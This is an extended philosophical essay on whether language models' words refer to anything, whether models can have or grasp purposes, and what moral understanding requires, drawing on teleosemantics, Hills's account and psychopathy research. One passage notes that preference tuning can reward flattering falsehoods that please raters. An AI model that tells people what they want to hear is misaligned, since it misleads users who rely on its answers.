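Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models easily meet the information condition, because the training text was written by people who live in the world and so carries information about it. The information is second-hand, but so is much of what people know. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and they learned what a university or a democracy is largely from other people. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, is less sure, because people often talk about things that are absent, past, false or fictional. A smoke alarm that went off whenever somebody mentioned fire would be a poor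 guide to fires. People who read about uranium have also handled rocks and burnt their fingers, whereas a text-only model has no first-hand experience to build on. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that depending completely on others in this way is a substantial difference.

The selection condition is harder to meet, because next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting the word that comes next in a text, whether or not the text is true. There are two proposals for how training could meet it.

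One is preference tuning. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the truer one. Tuning then strengthens the internal states that lead to true answers. A state that tracks which city is the capital of Poland survives because it tracks that, so its success depends on facts about Poland as well as on what people tend to write. The model may still name the wrong city. That would be a misrepresentation, like the frog's, which is possible only because the state has a function.

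Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as tuning should determine whether a model's text means anything, when models such as GPT-3 were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a text is has nothing to do with whether it means anything, since quite simple animals have meaningful internal states. That seems right. Tuning is also less marginal than it was when Grindrod wrote, and Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that it has become increasingly central to what models can do.

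A bigger worry is that real judges reward what seems true to them, along with agreement and good manners. If they prefer a flattering falsehood to an awkward fact, tuning selects for tracking their preferences rather than the facts. The proposal therefore works best where judges can check the answer, as with the capital of Poland, and less well for questions such as whether a lie was justified. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may fit the account better still, since whether code passes its tests doesn't depend on whether anyone likes it.

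Their argument from next-token prediction is more tentative. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that tracks the situation can predict the descriptions more efficiently than one that memorises them. The clearest example is the Othello model, whose internal representation of the board researchers could edit. They expect models to track situations this way only in limited domains, because ordinary conversation lacks the fixed pieces and exact rules of a board game.

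On this account, whether a model's internal states refer to anything depends on its history, which has a strange consequence that the account's defenders accept. Suppose somebody fills a new network with random numbers that happen to match a trained chatbot's exactly. Both would answer every question identically, but only the trained one's internal states would refer to anything. So if the account is correct, examining a model's answers and internals isn't enough to establish whether it refers, and one also has to know how it came to be as it is.

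A robot body doesn't help by itself either. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody trains the model further on whether the robot succeeds, so on this view its words gain no reference from the robot. Newer robot models learn from whether their movements work, and their internal states acquire new functions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim nothing about understanding. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them, and the same may be true of everything inside a language model.

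### Borrowed functions

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but denies that training supplies it. He thinks organisms achieve grounding by dealing with a world that matters to them. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and flee, and he argues that it is not convincing for systems selected for acceptable language. Any connection to the world in their training comes from human raters. He infers that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language.

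Cojocariu is right that the chatbot's connection to Warsaw comes through other people. Flies fed the frog's ancestors, whereas Warsaw did nothing to the chatbot, and a person who knew about the city marked its answer. But a pupil who learns capitals from a teacher's corrections is in a similar position, and she ends up able to refer to Warsaw. Cojocariu can reply that the pupil also has concerns of her own, since she gets hungry and can be hurt. His objection then depends on whether a system must have concerns to refer at all, or only to understand why something matters. Someone could accept that nothing matters to a language model and still think that some of its states are about Warsaw.

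A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, keeps the link between meaning and function but does not base function on training history. AI systems are artefacts, so on this proposal their functions come from what people design, deploy or use them for. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training consisted only of next-token prediction. Its parts get their functions by helping it answer, whether or not anyone knows how they help. Similarly, some minerals in ancient Roman concrete had the function of forming plates that resist cracking, because the plates help the concrete last in seawater, even though the Romans knew nothing about them.

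The proposal suits researchers who look inside models, since they usually want to explain how a model performs its current task. It also implies that the chatbot produced by coincidence would begin to refer once somebody used it for a task. But Harnad wanted meaning that doesn't depend on outsiders, and under this proposal meaning seems to depend on what users do with the model. If one company uses a model to give legal advice and another uses the same model to write courtroom dramas, the same internal state might represent the law in the first case and something else in the second.

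### Tracking the world or tracking the text

Williams also considers whether a state might come to be about something by resembling it, as a map does. Distances on a city map mirror distances on the ground. Researchers have found many such correspondences inside language models. For instance, the relations among a model's internal states for colour words mirror the similarities among colours. But correspondences can arise by chance. Distances between points in a frog's brain activity might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, and the frog would not thereby represent asteroids. Williams therefore requires that the system use the correspondence and that its success at some task depend on it.

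There is some evidence that models use their internal representations to answer questions. Merullo and colleagues found that models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to the internal state for the country. When they added the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" to the state for "China", the answer tended to move towards "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases.

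The difficulty is that text also mirrors the world. "Warsaw" often appears near "Poland", so the model might be using a map of which words go together, which would resemble real geography only because people mostly write about real geography. Williams suggests looking at cases where word pairings and geography probably differ. Writers often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, though neither city is the capital. Researchers could shift a model's internal arrangement towards the true capitals or towards the common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more.

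Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test. When they pushed a model's internal state for a city away from its true latitude and longitude, the model became much worse at naming the country, while pushing it towards the true position helped only slightly. They did not run the same test on word patterns. Williams also thinks that they judged the answers by the wrong standard. Their models had learned only by predicting text, so a successful answer for them is the likely word. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, "Warsaw" would remain a successful answer for such a model until people started writing something else, but it would become a failure for a model that preference tuning has pushed towards truth. Williams concludes that being confined to text is no barrier in principle, but that it is still open whether models actually use correspondences with the world.

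Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: carrying information, affecting behaviour, following familiar patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and arising by selection. Some of their evidence for the reasoning condition concerns what things are for. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about an object made of cloth and a long stick, and asked whether "mop" was the right word for it. They varied what its maker had intended, how it was built and how somebody used it. As with people, a defect in any of these made the model less likely to call the object a mop, and build and use mattered more than the maker's intention. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to infer that GPT-4 contains a causal model of mops, because their only evidence was its answers.

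Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that ChatGPT has a mind, even with all five conditions met. They define a mind as having beliefs, desires and intentions, which also require stable dispositions to act towards goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive.

### Speakers and their community

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on the speaker's intentions. Sita sees something stuck in the window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge what she said false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" meant. The paper extends this to all words, because a speaker's intentions also determine which conventions apply, such as whether "There is something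 in the boot" is about a car, as in British English, or footwear, as in Canadian English. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal, and not her concept of the sports equipment, explains why she said "bat".

They argue that a language model has no such intentions. Its tokens often don't match units of meaning, "bat" receives the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, and the model learns only how tokens go together. The same sort of network could process amino acids or a fish's brain activity without being able to distinguish them from words. So when a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is no fact about what its "bat" means. They say that readers supply an "ersatz meaning", as someone might for an ant's trail in the sand that happened to spell out a sentence, and that readers often learn something true this way.

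The claim about vectors is the weak point. "Bat" enters the network as the same vector every time, but each layer then adjusts that vector to fit the surrounding words. Grindrod explains that today's models differ in this way from older ones, which gave "bank" a single vector whether the text was about rivers or money. A chatbot answering a question about mammals therefore probably has a different internal state for "bat" from one discussing cricket, and that state influences what it writes next. By Hattangadi and Schoubye's own standard, this state begins to look like an unconscious intention.

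Those who deny that a model's words refer to anything have a fallback argument. If a community used exactly the same sentences as English, in the same patterns, but with wildly different meanings, training on its texts would produce the same network. This is probably true, but it shows only that the network by itself doesn't fix the meaning, which Coelho Mollo and Millière already accept.

Grindrod thinks we should explain how a language model uses words rather than look for mental content in it. Words already have meanings in a community before any particular speaker uses them. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who deal with a named thing directly, and so can add to what a community knows about it, from people who only pick up and pass on that information. Everyone alive today is in the second group for the name "Aristotle", but can still refer to him. Grindrod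 argues that language models are in the second group for every name they use.

Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the community's practice. Grindrod drops that requirement, but Hattangadi and Schoubye would insist on it. They cite Saul Kripke's example of somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. This person doesn't intend to use the name as others do, so the new use doesn't refer to the emperor.

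Grindrod's other source, Ruth Millikan, does not require such an intention. On her account, a word stays in use because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a particular use of it has meaning if that usefulness helps to explain why the word appeared. That usefulness does not help to explain the ant's trail, which is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks that it also does not help to explain the output of a program that looks only at the previous word, because such a program picks up too little about why people use words, whereas a language model picks up a great deal. He leaves open how words such as "that" could refer when no speaker points at anything or has anything in mind.

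If Grindrod is right, step 3 is false of the words a model produces. "Cruel" in a chatbot's answer would mean cruel whether or not anything inside the chatbot represented cruelty. But the critics could still deny that the chatbot grasps what is wrong with cruelty, because grasping that requires something in whoever uses the word.

### "Promise" and "cruel"

Everybody agrees that there are dogs and capital cities to refer to. With moral words, people disagree about what their own words refer to.

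"Promise" is probably the easier case. Like "university" and "democracy", it refers to a practice that people maintain through what they say and do, and much of that practice takes place in writing. A text-only model never encounters a coconut, but its training text is likely to contain actual promises, in letters, contracts and emails, and complaints from people who were let down. The information condition is therefore easier to meet for promises than for coconuts. People disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a promise made at gunpoint counts, but they can still refer to promises.

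"Cruel" both describes and condemns. The description covers things like hurting somebody for fun, and a model's link to these is about as good as its link to the rest of human life. Philosophers have long disagreed about the condemnation:

- Realists hold that an act's wrongness is a real feature of it, which moral words refer to.
- Expressivists hold that moral words express an attitude, such as disapproval, and don't work by referring. Grindrod explicitly sets such views of meaning aside.
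- Error theorists hold that moral words are meant to refer to a feature that no act actually has.

For a moral realist, it matters whether preference tuning makes a model track what is wrong or only what its raters condemn. The two differ only where the raters are mistaken, as raters in a slave-owning society would have been about slavery. In those cases, researchers could use a test like Williams's to tell which one the model tracks only if they had an independent record of what is wrong, like the atlas they can consult for capitals.

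Theories that tie meaning to causes face a similar problem when applied to people. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined two communities whose moral words respond to different features of acts. Such a theory implies that the communities are talking about different things, even though they seem to disagree about the same thing. The same puzzle would arise if a chatbot tuned by strict raters called a white lie wrong and one tuned by lenient raters called it fine.

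If expressivists are right, the question is whether a model has any attitude to express, not whether its moral words refer. If error theorists are right, nobody's moral words refer to wrongness, yet people can still explain why drowning a kitten is cruel and taking it to the vet is not. So a language model might be able to follow such an explanation even if its moral words don't refer. Successful reference wouldn't show that it can follow the explanation either, since a small child who has picked up "cruel" from her parents may apply it to the right acts well before she can see what is wrong with them.

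## Having a purpose and understanding a purpose

Trainers can teach wasps to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar, after which the wasps fly to anything that smells of TNT. Cappelen and Dever (2021) mention these wasps in *Making AI Intelligible* while asking how an AI system's outputs come to mean anything. The wasps also illustrate how loosely people use the word "purpose". A sniffer wasp's function is to find explosives, and its own goal is to get sugar. It doesn't understand what its flights are for, although its trainer does.

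So someone who denies that a language model has any "teleological" grasp (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) could be denying any of three things:

- That it has a function, meaning that it is for something, whether by design, by selection or by use.
- That it has ends of its own, meaning goals that matter to the system itself and that designers or users have not merely assigned to it.
- That it understands purposes, meaning that it can tell what something is for and use this in new cases. Someone who understands what a doorstop is for can pick a brick to do the job.

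### What it takes to have a function

Aristotle's *Physics*, from the fourth century BC, counts "that for the sake of which" a thing happens as one of four kinds of cause. For example, "to be healthy" can explain why a man is walking about. Aristotle never defines exactly what it is for one thing to be for the sake of another, but he insists that things can happen for a purpose without anyone thinking about it. Swallows build nests and spiders spin webs without deliberating, and plants send their roots down for nourishment.

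He also considers a rival view, which he partly credits to Empedocles, that front teeth come up sharp and molars broad by chance, and that animals whose parts happened to fit together survived while the others perished. Aristotle rejects this because teeth nearly always come up that way, and coincidences don't repeat so reliably. Darwin later showed how the rival view could explain this regularity, since offspring inherit the parts that helped their parents survive.

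Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) defines a purpose much more narrowly, as something brought about by the idea of it. A landlord builds a house because he has the idea of collecting rent. Only something with ideas can produce a purpose in this sense, which makes living things a puzzle. The parts of a tree exist for each other, as the parts of a watch do, but the tree also repairs itself and makes seeds. Kant thinks human minds have to judge organisms as if somebody had designed them, because we understand wholes by building them up from parts, but he does not conclude that somebody did. He thinks a higher kind of mind might explain the tree by mechanism alone, but that no human will ever explain even a blade of grass that way. He still wants scientists to push mechanical explanation as far as they can.

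The philosopher Larry Wright proposed an analysis in 1973 that needs neither a designer nor an "as if". On his account, the function of X is Z when:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but hearts are there because they pump. The same explanation applies to corkscrews, which are in kitchen drawers because they open bottles. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with redirecting the debate and thinks much of the later literature refines its idea, including work by people who would deny doing so.

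The account needed refining. Christopher Boorse imagined a leaking laboratory hose whose gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but nobody would call that its function. Many later versions therefore require a history of selection or learning, which teleosemantics also relies on.

On this analysis, a language model has functions, and so do many of its habits. Suppose a chatbot apologises constantly because judges rewarded apologies during preference tuning. The apologies are there because they please judges, so pleasing judges is their function, whether or not the developers wanted that. But having a function does not imply any understanding, since a heart has a function and understands nothing.

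Someone still has to decide what the function of a whole AI system comes from. Cappelen and Dever list three candidates, and they give different answers for a chatbot:

| Source of the function | What a chatbot might then be for |
| --- | --- |
| The designers' intentions | Giving useful answers, and perhaps earning money |
| The system's own survival, or whatever corresponds to survival for an AI | Pleasing users, since companies tend to keep popular models in service |
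| Humans and AI taken together | Whatever the pair is doing, such as a doctor and a chatbot working out a diagnosis |

They need an answer because they apply ideas from teleosemantics to AI. When the chess program AlphaZero moves its queen, the move might count as a judgement that this is a good square for the queen, because the designers built that part of the output to express such judgements. They leave open which notion of function to use, and suggest choosing whichever would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. That may be a sensible way to interpret outputs, but a function chosen because it helps interpreters need not matter to the system.

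### Four cases

| Case | Has a function? | Has ends of its own? | Understands what something is for? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes, keeping the room at a set temperature | Disputed | No |
| Heart | Yes, pumping blood | No, although the animal around it does | No |
| Chess program | Yes, playing chess well | Disputed | Arguably, within the game |
| Anthropologist studying a rain ceremony | Not as a person, unless people have a natural function, as Aristotle thought | Yes | Yes, though she doesn't expect it to rain |

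Whether a thermostat has a purpose is disputed because some of the early cyberneticists, who studied control and feedback in the 1940s, defined purpose by how a machine behaves. In their view, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose, but a clock has none of its own because its orderly motion isn't directed towards a final state. By this standard, a thermostat also has a modest purpose.

The philosopher Hans Jonas replied that they had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, but nothing is at stake for the torpedo itself, which is destroyed if it hits its target. Without Jonas's distinction, "ends of one's own" would cover every device with a feedback loop, and the expression would no longer be useful for asking what matters to whom.

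Suppose the chess program pushes a pawn to shut in an enemy bishop. If you take the bishop off the board, the program will probably play something else, so its choice of move depends on what the move achieves. This is a limited form of applying a purpose to a new case, and it seems to require no more of a stake in the outcome than the torpedo has. But the program has no information about what a game of chess is for. It will quickly beat a six-year-old even if the point of the game is to get her to like chess.

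### The argument from life

Jonas's distinction is the starting point for what is probably the strongest argument that language models cannot grasp purposes. It also draws on the enactivists, a school in philosophy and cognitive science that traces the mind back to the way living things keep themselves going. Put in order, it runs:

1. Only a living thing that can fare well or badly has ends of its own.
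2. Only a being with ends of its own can understand what anything is for.
3. Language models are not living things and cannot fare well or badly.
4. So language models cannot understand what anything is for.

The case for premise 1 starts from metabolism. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an organism must constantly take in new matter to replace what it loses, or it dies. Because it has to keep itself in existence, things can go well or badly for it. Enactivists give the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar's chemistry doesn't depend on the bacterium, but the sugar is food only because of what the bacterium needs. Jonas adds that we recognise need in other organisms because we are organisms ourselves, and that a pure mathematician of nature, who knew only shapes and motions, would miss it.

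The biologist Francisco Varela, writing with Andreas Weber, connected this to Kant. They argued that a cell, whose processes produce the very parts that carry them out, is a real natural purpose and not just something we have to judge as one. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, pointed out that self-production is all-or-nothing, so it cannot explain why one situation is better for a cell than another. He added that an organism must also detect when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to stay within them. The idea that minds depend on life is older than any of these writers. The Blog of the APA's *What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (2023) attributes it to Hegel and proposes his account as a standard for judging systems such as ChatGPT.

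One problem for premise 1 is that many human ends have little to do with staying alive. People go on hunger strike, or ruin their health to finish a novel. Enactivists can answer that a person also maintains habits, relationships and a sense of who she is, and that these can go well or badly. This is plausible, but it weakens the link to metabolism. If maintaining a pattern of conduct can be enough to give someone an end, it isn't obvious why the pattern has to be in something made of cells.

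Pope Leo and other Christians have a different reason to reject the premise as it stands. They believe that God has purposes but neither eats nor fares badly. Angels also pose a problem for the premise.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that models such as ChatGPT already have desires and intentions, along with beliefs and understanding. They reject arguments that begin from low-level computational details as instances of what they call the "Just an X" fallacy. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees that traditional philosophy of language and mind has built-in human-centred assumptions, but points out how thoroughly Cappelen and Dever would have to rebuild the field. Hattangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even the intentions needed to mean something by a word, so they would presumably deny that models have desires too.

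People often succeed in explaining what a chatbot does by what it wants, but they can also explain a chess program's moves by saying it "wants" to castle. To refute premise 1, someone would have to show that a model has a desire whose frustration is bad for the model, and nobody has shown that. Premise 1 isn't well established either. Every uncontroversial example of a being with ends is alive, but living things are the only kind of example we have had to study.

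### What the anthropologist knows

The anthropologist in the table seems to be a counterexample to premise 2. She watches villagers dance for rain. She doesn't think dancing brings rain, and she will fly home before the planting season. But she can tell that a dance on the wrong day would be useless to the villagers, and she could probably guess what they would do if the drummer fell ill.

She may also understand a function of the dance that the dancers don't. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that ceremonies like this can have a hidden function, such as holding a scattered group together. On Wright's analysis, holding the village together could be the function of the dance if it is part of why the village still dances, but bringing rain cannot be, because the dance doesn't bring rain. The anthropologist can understand both the dancers' purpose and the dance's function without having either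 as a purpose of her own.

However, premise 2 requires only that she have ends of some kind, not that she share the dancers' purpose, and she has many ends. She has been thirsty, has worried about money, and has gone to parties she didn't enjoy because her friends would be there. So her example shows that one can understand a purpose without having it, but neither her example nor any other human one could show that a being with no ends at all could do the same.

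Her own ends might give her information. Because she knows thirst and worry, she can guess how a drought feels to a farmer. But she has bought her food in supermarkets all her life, so much of what she knows about droughts must come from what farmers told her, and a language model can learn from what farmers say too. Her ends might also have given her the idea of a purpose. Perhaps someone who had never wanted anything could learn every fact about the dance and still lack the idea of doing one thing for the sake of another. That is the version of premise 2 that would exclude language models, and it is much harder to test.

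Biology gives some reason to doubt that only something that has purposes can understand them. A biologist can work out that a tapeworm's hooks are for holding on to the gut by asking which effect of the hooks explains why tapeworms have them, without imagining herself as a tapeworm. If Wright's account is roughly correct, understanding a function means understanding an explanation of this kind, and it isn't clear why only a creature with wants could follow one. Kant doesn't obviously help the critics. He thinks we see organisms as purposes because of how our understanding puts parts together into wholes, which has nothing directly to do with having needs. But his definition of a purpose mentions acting on an idea, and a critic could say that only an agent would know what acting on an idea is.

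Aristotle says that a helmsman knows what form a helm should have, while the carpenter who makes it knows which wood to use. This suggests that people who use a thing for their own ends know best what it is for, though the carpenter can learn its purpose by asking the helmsman.

The other example comes from an aside about people who try to prove what is already obvious. Aristotle says that a man blind from birth might reason about colours, and would presumably be "talking about words without any thought to correspond". Critics now say something very similar about language models, but the claim seems wrong about blind people. Someone who has never seen red doesn't know what it looks like, but can understand why stop signs are red and why repainting them green overnight would cause accidents. A model without ends might similarly understand what an umbrella is for without knowing what wanting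 is like. The comparison isn't perfect, since the blind person has four other senses and has ends, such as not being run over.

Critics could defend a narrower version of premise 2, conceding that a being without ends might follow an explanation of what something is for but denying that it could see the point. Following the explanation and seeing the point are hardly different for doorstops, but they seem to differ for funerals. Suppose someone knows that a funeral lets people grieve together and could organise a good one, but no loss could ever matter to her. She seems to be missing something about funerals, even if it's hard to say which question she would get wrong. This version is more plausible than the original, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that models can't grasp purposes that one can understand only by caring about something. Those probably don't include the purposes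 of umbrellas and tax forms, but they might include moral reasons, depending on what moral understanding requires.

### Whether models have anything at stake

Premise 3 is the easiest to accept for the models of 2026. A company can stop a model, leave its parameters on a disk for a year and start it again without harming it. Seeds and dried tardigrades can also pause for years, but once they revive they have to take in water and nutrients or die, whereas a running model doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Chris Olah has reported internal states resembling fear and grief, which would count against the premise if anyone could show that they are bad for the model.

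The premise could also stop being true. Someone could build an AI agent that has to earn money to pay for its own computing and is deleted when the money runs out. It would have to keep working to exist, and it could monitor its bank balance and act when the balance fell, much as Di Paolo requires. Jonas could reply that the chips would stay intact whether or not the agent earned anything, whereas an animal's body falls apart when its activity stops. Whether that difference matters is unclear, because the agent isn't the chips. If a critic thinks it doesn't matter, their argument applies only to today's models, and building such an agent could undermine it.

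None of the three premises depends on what developers trained the model to do. If the argument is sound, it applies equally to a model trained to be honest, play chess, or be kind to children. It would then establish the critics' conclusion, but it wouldn't support the exclusion claim that training for fluent text is the obstacle.

Suppose, in the reverse case, that a monastery raises a child to do nothing but continue texts, and rewards her only when her continuation matches the original. Her training objective is roughly next-token prediction. She also gets hungry and lonely, and would much rather be outside. She might never understand what a prayer is for, since nobody is trying to teach her, but the argument from life gives no reason to think she can't.

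## What moral understanding requires

A four-year-old girl may know from her mother that her brother was wrong to break a promise, but have no idea why. She lacks moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong. Critics can grant that a chatbot, like the girl, states many correct moral verdicts and still deny that it understands any of them. Whether they are right depends on what moral understanding requires beyond correct verdicts.

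### Six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential answer in 2009 and restated it in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015). On her account, someone who understands why an act is wrong correctly judges that it is wrong and what makes it wrong, and has six abilities that connect the two judgements. In the earlier example, Dan stayed in bed instead of driving his sister to her exam as he had promised. Suppose this was wrong because she was relying on his offer and he had no decent excuse.

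| Ability | In Dan's case |
| --- | --- |
| Follow another person's explanation | You hear that his sister had turned down a lift from a friend, and you see why that makes it worse |
| Explain it in your own words | You say that she would have made other plans if he hadn't offered |
| Get from the reason to the verdict | You hear only that she was counting on him and he couldn't be bothered, and you conclude that he did wrong |
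| Get from a reason to a verdict in a similar case | His sister texts the night before to say that a friend will take her, and you conclude that he may stay in bed |
| Get from the verdict to the reason | You hear that Dan did wrong that morning, and you pick out the promise, not the fact that he slept late on a weekday |
| Get from a verdict to a reason in a similar case | You hear that Dan did nothing wrong when he missed the exam run to pull a stranger out of a burning car, and you explain that a life matters more than an exam |

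These abilities come in degrees. The altered cases best distinguish understanding from recitation, because someone who has only memorised what to say about Dan will probably still condemn him when the case includes his sister's text.

Hills adds that nobody can understand why Dan was right to stay in bed, because he was not right to do so. People can also be wrong about whether they understand something, so a claim to understand is weak evidence of understanding, whether it comes from a chatbot or a person.

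Hills also separates understanding from knowledge. Suppose you read in a textbook full of mistakes that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths, and this claim happens to be correct. Hills thinks you don't know that he was evil, because you were lucky that the textbook was right on this point, but you can understand why he was. If she is right, errors in a language model's training text might sometimes deprive it of moral knowledge but not of moral understanding.

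A person could exercise every ability in the table in writing, and none is described in terms of feeling. Hills also requires a judgement that the act is wrong, which may look harder for a model. She describes judgements mainly by what they do: they represent the world, respond to evidence, and contribute to reasoning and action. She says only that they may also feel a certain way. So on her account, nothing obviously prevents a language model from understanding why Dan did wrong.

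Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that language models grasp morality even before preference tuning. On their theory of concepts, which resembles conceptual role theory, a child acquires the concept of fairness by connecting the word with effort, reward, rules and other things that people around her connect with it. They think training builds similar connections in a model, which therefore absorbs a society's moral concepts, including its disagreements. They conclude that some popular ways of aligning models may be counterproductive. If an untuned model answered that there was nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, they would hesitate to correct it, because the answer might reflect a moral outlook that some people have.

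Pock and colleagues ask for much less than Hills does. In their sense, the anthropologist at the rain ceremony has the villagers' concepts even though she doesn't expect rain. A model that has absorbed every outlook in its training text could explain why some people think spreading fake news is fine and why others think it is wrong. But to understand, in Hills's sense, why it is wrong, the model would also have to judge that it is wrong.

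### Taking someone's word for it

Suppose a very ill friend asks you to help her die. You don't know what to do, so you ask a priest whose judgement you rightly trust, and he says you may help her but doesn't say why. Hills thinks you can come to know what is right this way. But you won't understand why it is right, and if you act on his word, your act will lack full moral worth, because you aren't responding to the reasons that make it right.

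Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure" moral testimony. The ranked comparisons used in preference tuning come close to pure testimony because they leave out the judges' reasons. A model that learned its morals only from these comparisons would be like someone who does what a priest says without knowing why. However, models also train on sermons, court judgments, advice columns and arguments between flatmates, which are full of reasons.

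Hills accepts some moral deference, since children have to start with it and some adults need it too. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. He notices flagrant cases and can sometimes see a subtler one after somebody explains it, but he can't apply the explanation to the next case. Jones thinks he should take women's word for it when they call a man sexist. Critics suspect language models of roughly the same problem, that they follow explanations fairly well but fail on similar cases.

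In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa defends the rival view that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. An ethics professor and a first-year student may both know that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. For Sliwa, the professor understands this better because she knows more about it, including how someone can steal an idea, how plagiarism differs from breach of copyright, and which other explanations fail. In principle, somebody could tell the student all of this.

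Opponents point out that someone can know an explanation without understanding it. A patient may learn from her doctor how acid reflux makes asthma worse, remember every word and still not see how the parts fit together. Sliwa could reply that the patient lacks knowledge of how the parts are connected. The dispute matters less for language models than one might expect, because a model that knew enough about altered cases would have most of the abilities on Hills's list anyway.

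Sliwa also objects that Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. People who have been through a betrayal often seem to understand betrayal better than those who have only read about it. So the view that knowledge is enough for moral understanding could be harder for a language model to satisfy than Hills's view.

### Understanding, agency and moral concern

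Critics add further requirements to Hills's list, but some of these are requirements for moral agency, which is the capacity to act for moral reasons and answer for what one does. Whether people owe a being moral concern is a separate question, since they owe it to a newborn baby, who understands nothing about morality and can't answer for anything. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that crediting a system with competence or agency doesn't automatically imply that it has experiences or a welfare of its own. In principle, a system could explain well why torture is wrong even if it couldn't be tortured itself.

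### Feeling

Pope Leo, like many others, thinks that understanding requires feeling. On this view, someone who doesn't feel for other people can't really see why hurting them is wrong. Psychopaths are the obvious test case, because they show little empathy or guilt but can reason as well as anyone else.

*Psychopaths and blame* describes a task, designed for children, on which much of the argument rests. Researchers describe something a child shouldn't do at school, then ask whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three agree that talking in class would then be acceptable, but say that hitting and pulling hair would still be wrong. They can distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones, which depend on someone's authority. The psychologist Blair tested a small group of psychopaths, who could not do this reliably. The usual explanation is that their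 lack of empathy stops them from seeing that a victim's suffering is in itself a reason not to hurt someone, even if a teacher allows it.

But Blair's psychopaths tended to say that everything was wrong no matter who allowed it, which is the opposite of the mistake this explanation suggests. Someone who can't see the victim's suffering as a reason should treat hair-pulling like talking in class, and say that both are fine with the teacher's permission. A prisoner who hopes for early release has a motive to say that everything is wrong.

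*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* reports a larger test of 109 prisoners, which used forced choices to make strategic answers harder. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told moral wrongs from conventional ones, although some components of the score did. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found that psychopathy correlated only weakly with unusual decisions in moral dilemmas (0.16) and with unusual moral reasoning (0.10). Even the higher correlation means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's decisions.

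Even the 0.16 may overstate the problem. In a typical dilemma, you can save five people from a train by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge onto the track. The analysis counted willingness to push him as the unusual answer. But utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, may also be willing to push him, and we don't usually conclude from this that they don't understand morality.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, by contrast, reports that psychopathy did affect people's judgements when researchers asked about emotional distress and physical harm separately. It argues that standard dilemmas can miss a difficulty with other people's distress because they test abstract principles.

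Those who think moral understanding requires feeling can also reply that psychopaths merely report what they have learned other people call wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study designed to separate people's own moral judgments from their knowledge of society's. Some American online workers said whether they found an act acceptable themselves, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

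A lack of empathy seems to do surprisingly little damage to people's ability to recognise moral wrongs. But sorting wrongs into two kinds is much easier than explaining them, so the prisoners' success shows only a small part of what Hills requires. Psychopaths have also felt pain, boredom and humiliation, so their results are weak evidence about a system that may never have felt anything.

### Consciousness

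Could a being that felt nothing at all understand morality? Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that it could not. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie might give to charity or betray its friends, and would feel neither pleasure nor guilt about it. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the work they do. Her argument runs roughly like this:

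1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one has to know from experience what pain is like.
2. A being that feels nothing has no such experience, and it can't value anything either.
3. Acting for a moral reason requires understanding and valuing what is at stake.
4. So a being that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons, and isn't a moral agent.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. Véliz doesn't require it to have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

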